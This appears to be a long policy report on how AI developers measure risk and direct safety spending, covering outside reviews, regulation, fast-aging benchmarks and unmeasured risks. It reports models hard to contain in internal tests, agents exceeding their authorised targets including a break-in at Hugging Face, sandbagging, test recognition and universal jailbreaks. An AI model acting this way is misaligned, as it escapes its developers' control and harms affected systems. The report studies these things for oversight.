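Anthropic acknowledges that safety work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". It publishes a roadmap of safety goals partly to counter this, and says it will try not to lower goals just because it has missed them.

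On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. Both companies reportedly had models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, and others said training should stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

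OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. An unreleased model can't help a stranger plan an attack, but it can still write the company's code, help to train its successor and break out of a test environment. For misalignment, deciding to use a model internally may therefore matter more than deciding to sell it.

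The report can support opposite conclusions. The tests are affecting decisions if employees are alarmed and the models remain unreleased, but if training continues at full speed on models the company struggles to control, the tests are not affecting the decisions that matter most. The employees' beliefs are also weaker evidence than the tests behind them, and an outsider can't tell how many employees hold each view.

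### Where the safety money goes

Public figures on safety spending are rare, and most are totals or pledges, such as Anthropic's 6% of research compute. A total doesn't show whether a company spends most on the hazards where it measured the most risk, or whether the spending is effective.

The best published example of a measurement directing safety work is Amazon's decision to focus that work on radiological weapons after its trial of attack planning. Other companies may make such decisions privately. Anthropic requires its Responsible Scaling Officer to oversee the allocation of "sufficient resources" to its policy, but the policy doesn't require the company to publish a budget or explain why it funded one mitigation and not another.

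Companies have some good reasons to keep detailed budgets secret. Attackers could learn from them which defences are weak, and rivals could learn how a company uses its computing power. But a company could still publish the share of its safety spending that goes to each broad hazard, along with its estimate of the risk before and after mitigation. Outsiders could then see whether a hazard that accounts for a third of the estimated risk gets only a thirtieth of the money, and ask the company why.

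### Who checks the developer's numbers

METR has done most of the outside checking at Anthropic. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low, relying partly on a survey of its own staff. In one of its early reviews, METR (2026) found that the survey was small and gave little evidence about the overall risk, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion only because other evidence had since appeared, including METR's own tests, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

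That spring, METR also ran a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, each of which gave METR access to its most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers misalignment risks from AI agents used inside the four companies. The terms of later reviews at Anthropic varied widely. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5.1 before its release, without payment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the company's reasoning about misalignment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers research speed.

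| Review | What METR could use | What Anthropic could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1, 1 September | Ten working days with the model, scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview | Edit it, subject to METR's approval |
| Misalignment, 20 October | The internal version of the risk report | Veto or redact it, though it redacted nothing |
| Research speed, 5 November | Extensive private data | Redact private information, which removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

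Anthropic announced a closer arrangement with independent evaluators in October. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes "employee-like access" for a METR team and reports work with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) puts the METR team at six people. The terms are better than before. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto publication and can demand redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the inspectors that regulators place in large banks, but those inspectors have legal powers, whereas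 METR depends on the company's consent.

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make sure that such access produces useful results. The study of research speed shows the difference between access and evidence. METR's staff saw a great deal and could publish their main conclusions freely, but readers can't check the reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the best evidence to avoid helping other developers. The public has gained a useful second opinion from people with less reason to be optimistic, but still has to take it on trust. Irene Solaiman, who heads policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) also reports doubts about the state of the science and the field's independence.

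In a follow-up letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress complained that the company had not fully explained which models, dates and kinds of test its review of 141,006 runs covered. They also said it had not fully explained whether it could now confirm that the three incidents it reported were the only ones. Without those answers, outsiders can't tell how well a rate calculated from the review applies to other models, periods or kinds of test.

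### What the law requires

Two laws now give company frameworks some legal weight, and a third initiative would make companies' mitigations easier to compare.

| | What it requires on mitigations | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| METR's access to Anthropic | No set test of any mitigation; METR publishes its own risk assessments | Voluntary agreement |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers publish how they apply mitigations, review whether they are adequate, and use third parties to assess their effectiveness | State law, in force since January 2026 |
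| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Signatories set criteria for acceptable risk, with a safety margin for uncertainty about mitigations, and make safeguards robust against attack | Voluntary code for showing compliance with the binding AI Act |
| PRIMER | Companies describe their mitigations in a consistent form | Proposed standard with no legal force |

SB 53 follows what California's advisers called a "trust but verify" approach. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that the law leaves companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and lets public bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have followed with similar frameworks. The approach makes sense while regulators know less than companies do. However, because the law sets no minimum level of effectiveness, a company can comply by accurately describing a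 weak process.

The penalties may even encourage companies to make vague promises. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1m for each violation of its own framework, although it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A promise of "appropriate" safeguards is much harder to break than a promise to block 99% of a given set of attacks. The maximum fine for a single violation is also less than the $1.9m cost of the laboratory trial of novices, so a company considering only the fine might find it cheaper to skip a good study than to run one.

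The EU Code goes further by requiring a safety margin that allows for the limits of the company's tests and for uncertainty about how well its mitigations work. These are the two weaknesses that matter most when a developer relies on a red team's results. Signatories send their frameworks and a report on each model to the EU's AI Office, so a regulator can question evidence that the public never sees. Companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they meet the AI Act. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. The Code doesn't set the size of the margin, so the requirement's usefulness will depend on whether the AI Office rejects margins that are too small.

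PRIMER comes from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, which also runs the database of proposed mitigations. If companies reported their mitigations in one format, outsiders could see which companies use which mitigations. To find out which ones work, outsiders would still need companies to publish tests with and without each mitigation, which neither PRIMER nor SB 53 requires.

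## How can measurement keep pace with systems that change every few months?

A test result describes one version of a system at one time. Developers release new models every few months, and between releases they add tools, raise computing budgets and sell to new kinds of customers. Results that were accurate in spring can therefore misdirect safety spending by autumn.

### How a measurement goes out of date

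A measurement can go out of date when models master the test, when its answers leak into their training data, when the system gains new tools or uses, or when attackers find new methods.

FrontierMath Tier 4 shows how quickly models can master a test. It began as 50 research-level mathematics problems, which can take experts weeks to solve, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. When the test came out in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. GPT-5 Pro later scored 13% and GPT-5.4 Pro 38%, and in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) reported that AI had solved every problem at least once and that Epoch AI considered the test saturated. A better model could gain only two or three points, so the test can no longer measure progress.

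Mistakes in a test also matter more as models approach the maximum score. The change log of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 12 problems corrected and seven removed in June 2026. Such errors hardly affected scores when models failed nearly everything, but they largely determine the score of a model that can solve almost every problem without errors in it.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults for models to fix, became unreliable because of both errors and leaks. OpenAI tracks this kind of ability under its Preparedness Framework, so the test mattered for safety as well as marketing. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that an older model had often failed. The audit found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%), mostly checks that rejected correct solutions. Those 82 problems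 make up 16% of the whole set, so a model that solved all the others would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

Every leading model that OpenAI tested had also seen some of the problems or solutions in training. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a problem and its fix when given only the problem's reference number. OpenAI stopped reporting the score.

AISI's suite of short cyber tasks has become too easy for recent models. Six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even though AISI limited it to 2.5 million tokens per task. Without that limit, recent models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. METR has a similar problem with its software tasks, and warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.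 Choices in the analysis matter more near the upper end of what the tasks can measure. In March, METR (2026) found that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, but affected earlier models less.

New tools and uses can make a result obsolete even if the test still works. Suppose the medical chatbot gains the ability to send prescriptions to a pharmacy. Its rate of wrong doses may stay at 1%, but fewer people would read each answer before it took effect, so more of the errors would cause injuries. A larger computing budget can also make a result obsolete. AISI and the security company Irregular found that models released since November 2025 can make good use of 10 to 50 times more tokens than typical cyber tests allow.

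Attackers can make a result obsolete when nothing about the system has changed, for example by publishing a universal jailbreak.

### How much can change between tests

If a capability doubles every d months and a developer tests it every k months, it can grow between tests by a factor of

2^(k/d).

With a doubling time of four months and a test every six, that is 2^1.5, or 2.8 times.

Recent estimates suggest that AI capabilities in cyber and software tasks double every few months. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task that models could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated eight months. AISI puts METR's equivalent figure for software tasks at 4.2 months. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a doubling time of 5.7 months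 since 2024, from a separate study by Lyptus Research that tested models with ten security professionals.

| Doubling time | Growth in 3 months | Growth in 6 months | Growth in 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months (AISI, November 2025) | 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
| 5.7 months (Lyptus) | 1.4 times | 2.1 times | 4.3 times |
| 4.7 months (AISI, February 2026) | 1.6 times | 2.4 times | 5.9 times |
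| 4.2 months (METR's tasks) | 1.6 times | 2.7 times | 7.2 times |

Suppose a developer wants stronger safeguards in place before its models can complete eight-hour cyber tasks, and tests every six months. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it grows about 2.4-fold between tests. The developer therefore has to act once a model reaches 8 / 2.4 = 3.3 hours, because models just below that level could reach eight hours before the next test. If the safeguards also take six months to build, the developer has to allow for 12 months of growth and start work at about 1.4 hours. It would also need to allow for measurement error by starting earlier still.

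The margin also depends on a doubling time that may be wrong. A developer that relied on AISI's November 2025 estimate would have set its trigger at 4.8 hours. At the February rate, a model just under that trigger could reach 11.5 hours by the next test. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. A cautious developer should use the shortest plausible doubling time. Harm also need not grow in proportion to task length.

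More frequent testing allows a smaller margin but can make each test worse. Anthropic (2023) originally required tests every three months. In October 2024, after finishing one round three days late, it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed attempts to draw out a model's full ability. That is a good reason, but at a doubling time of 4.7 months, the change raises the necessary margin from 1.6-fold to 2.4-fold. In the same revision, Anthropic dropped its fixed sixfold buffer.

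### Tests that fall behind

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, model mathematically what happens when testers don't keep up. They place every danger on a single scale of severity. The testers' estimate is the highest level that any test has detected, so it is a lower bound on what the system can do. How far the estimate lags behind the system's true level depends on the detection rate r, which measures how well the tests cover each part of the scale.

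If the rate is constant, the chance that the tests have missed a crossing, when the system is already x levels past the threshold, is

e^(−r × x).

With a rate of 0.5 and a system five levels past the threshold, this is e^(−2.5), or 8%. Now suppose the testers had no money for harder tests, so that the rate drops to 0.1 from one level above the threshold. The chance of missing the crossing becomes

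e^(−(0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4)) = 41%.

Bova and colleagues report the same jump, from just under 10% to 40%. Quadrupling the detection rate near the threshold keeps the chance of a miss at around 10%, even if the harder tests are poor. The chance of a miss exceeds 80% if the threshold lies beyond the point where testing becomes sparse.

If all the effort goes into the hardest tests, the estimate stays low while the system becomes more dangerous, and the developer gets little warning before the threshold. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the money between tests near the current estimate and more severe ones. AISI's cyber suite shows why the severe tests need to be ready early. Its longest task takes 12 hours, so it can't detect capabilities beyond that, and models reached that point before longer tasks were ready.

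The model's numbers are only illustrative. It assumes that tests never raise false alarms, and detection rates are hard to estimate in practice. It is still useful for planning because it shows that a set of tests can work well for years and then fail abruptly. Bova and colleagues also describe a failure that better tests can't prevent, in which a company close to a deadline dismisses the first warning as a false positive.

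### Retesting when the system changes

Developers can test a system when it changes as well as on a fixed schedule. Sensible triggers for a new test include a jump in general ability, a new tool, a much larger computing budget and a new group of users. Testing only new releases is not enough, because an update to an existing model can also make it more capable, as AISI found with Mythos Preview.

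Full tests are too slow to repeat after every change. A METR time-horizon evaluation involves about 1,000 runs, six for each task. The runs could in theory be finished in a day, but METR usually needs one to two weeks because equipment fails and people have to check suspicious runs for cheating. When METR updated its results in May 2026, it had no measurement for GPT-5.5 or two other recent models.

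The practical approach is to run a short test on every new version and the full test when the short test's score rises by a set amount. If a 20% rise in capability triggers the full test, the safety margin must cover that rise plus any growth while the full test runs, which is about 7% over two weeks if capability doubles every 4.7 months. Testing every six months would require a much larger margin, because capability would grow to 2.4 times its starting level between tests. However, this approach works only if the short test detects the kind of progress that matters.

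### New questions and old trends

Keeping questions private makes leaks less likely. Epoch AI published only two of the 50 Tier 4 problems, but OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath, has access to 28 of the other 48. Epoch AI holds back the remaining 20 and can use them to check for leaks, because a model that had learned from the shared problems should do better on those. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the shared problems and 55% of the held-back ones. The difference was not statistically significant, and a leak would have produced the opposite pattern. The check takes almost no extra work once the problems exist, but with so few of them it would miss a small leak.

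Models mastered FrontierMath in 14 months even though its questions were private, so testers also need a supply of harder questions. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) uses 68 problems that were unsolved in August 2026 and has a computer check each proof. No solutions existed to leak, and the test needs no answer key that could contain errors. At a budget of $300 per problem, testing one model costs up to $20,400. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%. Few safety tests can work this way, because a computer cannot verify, for example, that a plan for a biological attack would succeed. They mostly need questions written privately by specialists, which OpenAI calls resource-intensive but increasingly necessary.

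When a test is updated with new questions, its results can't be compared with old ones unless the two versions share some questions. Suppose an old model scored 60% on last year's test and a new model scores 60% on this year's harder one. If the old model answered 18 of the 30 shared questions correctly and the new model answered 27, the new model is clearly better. The shared questions are the most likely to have leaked, so testers should check whether new models do unusually well on them compared with fresh questions of similar difficulty.

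METR expanded its task suite in January 2026. Adding more long tasks reduced the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon from 4.4 to 2.3 times the best estimate. However, METR (2026) did not retest any model from before 2023, so it had to join old and new estimates to compare the long-term trends. It also found that the trend depended somewhat on the mix of tasks. Only five of the 31 longest tasks had measured human times, and the rest relied on estimates.

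Changes to the test set-up cause the same difficulty. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that an upgrade to the surrounding software in February 2026 raised scores significantly. Epoch AI retested only the most important models and removed older results from its default graph. It also retested only a selection of models when it raised the token budget for FrontierMath tenfold, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. Anyone comparing scores from before and after these changes would mistake part of the new set-up's effect for progress in the models.

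A developer can get both comparable and accurate results by running two versions of a test. A fixed version shows the trend, while a second uses the best available tools, budget and questions to inform decisions about safeguards and release. AISI already does something similar, with a fixed token limit on its short tasks and up to 40 times as many tokens on its simulated networks. Running both versions costs more, but a developer that relied on the fixed one alone for a release decision would underestimate what attackers could do.

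### Shorter tests through item response theory

*Item response theory*, which psychologists developed for human exams, can make tests shorter and put results from different questions on one scale. For each question, it estimates a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which is how sharply the question separates strong from weak candidates. For each AI model, it estimates an ability θ. The probability that the model gives the desired answer is

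P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

A model with an ability of 1 has an 88% chance of correctly answering a question with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 2. If the difficulty is 2 instead, the chance falls to 12%. On a safety test, "ability" might mean the tendency to refuse harmful requests.

The information that a question provides about a model's ability is a²P(1 − P), where P is the model's chance of passing and a is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. This is highest when the model has an even chance of passing. In *adaptive testing*, a computer picks the most informative question, updates its estimate of the model's ability after the answer, and repeats. Because this method can estimate ability from whichever questions a model answered, testers can gradually replace old questions and keep scores on the same scale.

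*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study with Britain's AI Security Institute, applied the method to eight safety benchmarks and up to 192 models. On three of the benchmarks, about ten adaptively chosen questions were enough to estimate a model's full score, which reduced the testing needed by 97–99%. One of these benchmarks has 1,318 questions, so a developer that tested 50 versions of a model during training would need about 500 answers instead of 65,900.

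The method is no cheaper to run than a test of ten random questions, but its error was 18–34% lower. The advantage shrinks as tests get longer, and with 50 questions, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, also found that adaptive testing works on varied safety benchmarks, but ceiling effects were substantial.

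Item response theory can't make a saturated test informative. A question with a discrimination of 1.5 provides about 100 times less information about a model whose ability is four points above the question's difficulty than about a model whose ability matches it. A developer would therefore need about 100 such easy questions to learn as much as from one harder question matched to the model's ability. Calibration also requires a lot of data, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected about a million answers. They caution that the same questions may not remain informative for future models, and that a short test is no more valid than the benchmark it replaces.

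The method can also help outsiders decide when to retest. A company can change the model behind a product without changing its name. A 40-question test distinguished 99.5% of model pairs on at least one benchmark, so an auditor could run one every week at little cost. The researchers also told models to be extra cautious during a test. They caught at least 94% of these runs by looking for odd patterns of answers and comparing the results with the model's past ability. This partly addresses the problem of models that recognise tests, but nobody has shown that it would catch a model trained to evade it.

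### Automated red teaming

Human red teams are slow, and a developer has to repeat their work whenever it changes a safeguard. Anthropic reported on 19 October 2026 that it had built an automated red team and compared it with participants in its bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding weaknesses. The comparison covered eight questions and three generations of classifiers for biological weapons. The automated system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months.

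This makes it much easier to keep measurements current, because a developer could attack every new classifier within two days, before release, and compare it with the previous one under the same conditions. Anthropic aimed to outperform the combined contributions of hundreds of participants, and judged that it had. Its announcement gives only these summary results, for one kind of safeguard and one subject, so it does not show how well the system would do against other safeguards or how much each attack cost.

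The result also makes older measurements less reassuring. When a red team needs 50 hours to break a safeguard, the developer assumes that an attacker would need similar effort, but an attacker with an automated system could leave it running over a weekend. Developers that estimate risk from the time needed to evade safeguards should therefore repeat the estimate for attackers who use AI, and include the cost of computing power as well as working hours.

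### Monitoring after release

Tests before release can't cover every user, tool and method of attack. In its 2025 report on safeguards, Anthropic acknowledged that the safeguards' effectiveness may change over time. It planned to continue monitoring, run bug bounties, gather intelligence about attackers and fix problems quickly. Records from real use are the best evidence of which risks are growing, and therefore of where additional money should go.

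Counts of detected misuse are easy to misread. If a developer finds 200 cases this month and found 100 last month, misuse may have doubled, or it may have stayed the same while a better monitor caught 80% of cases instead of 40%. The developer can tell these apart by regularly sending planted examples of misuse through its monitor and counting how many the monitor catches. The developer also needs the total number of conversations, because more customers will produce more cases even if the rate of misuse stays the same.

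Incidents can also lead to new tests. After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built an evaluation that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. This is strong evidence of progress on this fault. But because Astra never went beyond the target, the test can show whether the fault returns but not whether Astra's successor is safer.

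### How quickly a developer must respond

A safeguard that fails after release doesn't always cause harm immediately. Clymer and colleagues, whose method for turning red-team results into a risk estimate was described earlier, use this delay in their safety case. They simulate attackers who start their projects at different times and need months to finish. At some point in the simulation, a universal jailbreak appears and the safeguards stop working completely. Risk then rises gradually as attackers make faster progress with the unprotected model.

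In their example, risk crosses the acceptable level three months after the jailbreak appears. The developer has promised to correct any dangerous deployment within one month of seeing the problem, by repairing the safeguards or, if that fails, by restricting access. The promise is good enough as long as

time to notice + time to correct < time until risk crosses the threshold.

With one month for the correction, the developer has up to two months to notice.

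Clymer and colleagues want red-teaming to continue throughout a model's life, including searches for jailbreaks on social media and black markets. If a developer tested its safeguards only every six months, and a jailbreak was equally likely to appear at any time, the chance of a test within two months of the jailbreak appearing would be only one in three. The developer would also need a way to notice failures it caused itself, such as the setting that switched off Anthropic's filters for contractors.

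The three months come from example inputs, and several changes would make a one-month correction too slow:

- The harm takes days, or needs only a few answers from the model.
- News of the jailbreak attracts more attackers. The simulation assumes that the number and timing of attempts stay the same.
- Risk is already close to the threshold when the safeguards fail.
- The developer has published the model's weights, so it can't repair the safeguards or restrict access.

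The argument therefore works much better for slow, difficult projects, such as building a biological weapon, than for cyberattacks or fraud. A developer that wants to rely on it should also practise the response, as Clymer and colleagues suggest, and measure how long it takes. Restricting access to a popular product could cost a company a lot of revenue, and a promise to do so within a month provides little protection if executives would spend that month debating it.

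### AI systems that test AI systems

Most ways of speeding up measurement use AI to write questions, attack safeguards or grade answers. This creates errors that more testing won't remove. A grader built from the same model as the system under test may share its blind spots and approve its wrong answers. An AI red team may be excellent at some kinds of attack but never try others that a person would think of, so bug bounties remain useful even after the automated system outperforms them.

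Using an AI model as a tester can distort the results. To check whether models had memorised solutions from SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI gave GPT-5 each problem with its solution and had it question other models for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 could have revealed the solution in its questions, making a model that hadn't seen it before appear to have memorised it. OpenAI therefore used a second AI judge to check for this, and people reviewed the strongest cases OpenAI published.

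Human review is the main protection against an AI grader's mistakes, but it is slow. If people review a random 300 of the many conversations a grader has passed and find no missed failures, the developer can be 95% confident that the grader missed failures in no more than 1% of the conversations it passed. At ten minutes each, that review takes 50 hours. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take 500 hours, because people would have to review 3,000 conversations and again find no missed failures. A developer can't spend that long on every test of every version, so it should keep the most thorough human review for results that could change which safeguard it builds or whether it releases the model.

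## What should be done about risks that cannot yet be measured?

A developer that ranks mitigations by measured risk will tend to neglect harms that are rare, slow or unprecedented, because it has few measurements of them. This is the most serious objection to letting measurement guide safety work. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) raises it against governments that wait for evidence before regulating AI, but it applies equally to a company's safety budget.

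They argue that the available evidence is a biased sample of the risks. Some harms are harder to study than others. For example, developers can easily train a model not to make openly hostile statements about a group, but subtler biases in how it describes people persist. Unprecedented harms leave no record until they happen. The space shuttle Challenger had launched successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986. Companies also control much of the evidence. Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Lawyers advise companies against describing dangers in writing because an opponent in court could use the documents, so a company that measures a risk may be creating evidence against itself.

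Ziosi and colleagues found few open problems in some areas of AI risk management, but they caution that this may be because people understand those areas too poorly to say what the problems are.

OpenAI prioritises a risk only if it can be measured. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the company tracks capabilities whose risk is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that a capability must meet all five criteria. OpenAI puts less understood dangers, such as autonomous replication and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), into separate "research categories" and develops tests for them. The criteria are sensible for deciding which tests to run regularly, but they would be a poor way to divide a budget, because a gradual harm such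 as growing dependence on chatbots could fail two of them however severe it became.

### When an unknown risk counts as zero

Suppose a developer has $5m to spend. Harm X costs society $20m a year according to good measurements, and $5m would remove 40% of it, saving $8m a year. For the same $5m, the developer could instead cut the probability of harm Y by 30%. Y is a disaster that would cost $1bn, but it has never happened and nobody has measured its probability. The developer leaves that probability blank in its spreadsheet, where the blank counts as zero, and spends the money on X.

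Specialists think the chance of Y is somewhere between 1% and 5% a year. The mitigation for Y would then save between $3m and $15m a year. It beats the mitigation for X if

p × $1bn × 0.3 > $8m, so p > 2.7%.

The developer therefore only needs to know whether the probability is above or below 2.7%. That is much easier than estimating the exact probability, and specialists can argue about it usefully. Leaving the cell empty amounts to treating the probability as zero, which none of them believes.

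A developer could equally make the opposite mistake and fund the mitigation for Y because the disaster sounds frightening. If the true chance is 0.1%, that mitigation saves $300,000 a year, and the developer would give up $8m by choosing it. The objection is a good reason to put a range in the empty cell, but not to spend more on unmeasured harms than on measured ones.

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. AI capabilities advance rapidly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, and waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed to serious harm.

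In 2025, several companies released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A laboratory trial later tested models from that period with novices, but its result was inconclusive. If the companies had waited for it, they would have lost months and still not known whether they needed the safeguards. Bengio and colleagues also find that reliable testing before release has become harder, so waiting may bring less evidence than people hope.

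Three positions have emerged on what to do in the meantime.

**One position is that governments should act only on demonstrated marginal risk.** Casper and colleagues quote the investor Martin Casado, who argued in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024) that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand what AI adds to the risks of other computer systems. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, argued similarly when he vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024. In a more moderate statement on Stanford RegLab's website, 17 researchers demand strong evidence only for "highly committal" policy and call for more research and transparency. Casper and colleagues point out that five of the 17 had industry ties that the statement did not disclose, and that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. Both points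 are reasons for suspicion, but neither refutes the argument that a costly rule should address a real risk.

*Affirmative safety* (2024) argues that a lack of clear evidence of danger is not enough to establish safety. As a precaution, regulators could require developers to show that they understand how their systems work and that their safeguards keep certain risks below acceptable levels. But that proof depends on measurements that don't yet exist. A strict requirement could therefore block every powerful model, including the safe ones, while companies could satisfy a loose one with a well-written argument.

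In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan criticise precaution. They accept that it is sometimes warranted, but want a stronger justification for restrictions that rest on anticipated harm, burden companies not directly responsible for the harm, or bypass normal lawmaking. The US government once restricted encryption software because criminals might use it, and encryption later became the basis of online banking. Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that restricting AI models gives only a few months' protection, because freely downloadable models soon catch up.

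**Developers should quantify these risks anyway and publish the uncertainty.** *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) criticises AI companies for not defining how much risk they will tolerate and not assessing risk even semi-quantitatively. SaferAI's risk model for cybercrime is an example of such an assessment. Narayanan and Kapoor have objected that probabilities for the most extreme AI risks mean little because no past data exist to calibrate them. They are right about the calibration, but a developer that spends nothing on harm Y is still acting as if its probability were below 2.7%, and publishing a range at least lets others dispute that assumption.

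Much of this argument concerns laws, which bind everyone and are hard to repeal. A company needs less evidence before adding a filter to its own product, because it can remove the filter next month. Casper and colleagues also distinguish *substantive* rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from *process* rules, which govern how they work. Poor understanding of a risk is a reason to move quickly on requirements to register models, report incidents and assess risks, even where it may justify postponing a ban, because these requirements produce the missing evidence. They create some paperwork for companies, and may lead to stricter rules later if the evidence is alarming.

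### What expert judgement can supply

Two large surveys, one about mitigations and the other about risks, show how much a developer can learn from experts when it lacks measurements.

Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, invited 303 experts, of whom 76 completed the survey. The experts rated whether each of 27 mitigations would effectively reduce four risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democracy, weapons and other serious threats to public health, and harmful discrimination. They also picked the ten measures that would work best together. The study used both sets of answers to choose eight priorities, which it lists in this order:

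| Measure | Experts who agreed it would be effective (range across the four risks) |
|---|---|
| Third-party audits of models before release | 62–87% |
| Incident reports and sharing of security information | 70–91% |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 66–75% |
| Risk assessments before release | 70–86% |
| Risk committees, internal auditors and similar structures | 59–79% |
| Limits set by a third party that halt development or release | 51–78% |
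| Filtering of inputs and outputs | 51–84% |
| Outside review of how companies test for dangerous capabilities | 63–83% |

Audits, incident reports and risk assessments did best on the two criteria combined. Filtering is the only measure that acts directly on harmful requests and answers. Most of the other measures help people find out about dangers, so experts who were asked how to reduce risk largely recommended getting better information about it.

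These figures record perceived effectiveness. Uuk and colleagues asked the experts to imagine every measure backed by law, carried out properly and enforced by a capable regulator, which is often not the case. An 87% agreement rate also doesn't show whether audits would remove 5% or 50% of the risk, so it can't be used as the "fraction removed" in a budget calculation. The survey did not fully account for costs, and only 7.9% of respondents worked in industry, compared with 17.2% of those invited. The survey is useful for choosing which mitigations to test first.

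In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025 using the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100bn in losses.

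The experts estimated that 18 of the 24 risks each had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if organisations and governments took no further measures. With "pragmatic" and cost-effective mitigations, five remained above 10%, and none fell below 5%. The table shows four of the risks they judged most severe.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe without new mitigations (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
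|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |

The intervals describe uncertainty about the panel's average opinion, and that average could be far from the truth. Most experts expected substantial harm, but they disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe, especially for risks with no historical record, such as misaligned AI. The ranking is also fragile, because the average severity scores of the top five risks ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49 on a five-point scale. Overreliance on AI came 20th by severity but eighth when the experts named their three greatest concerns.

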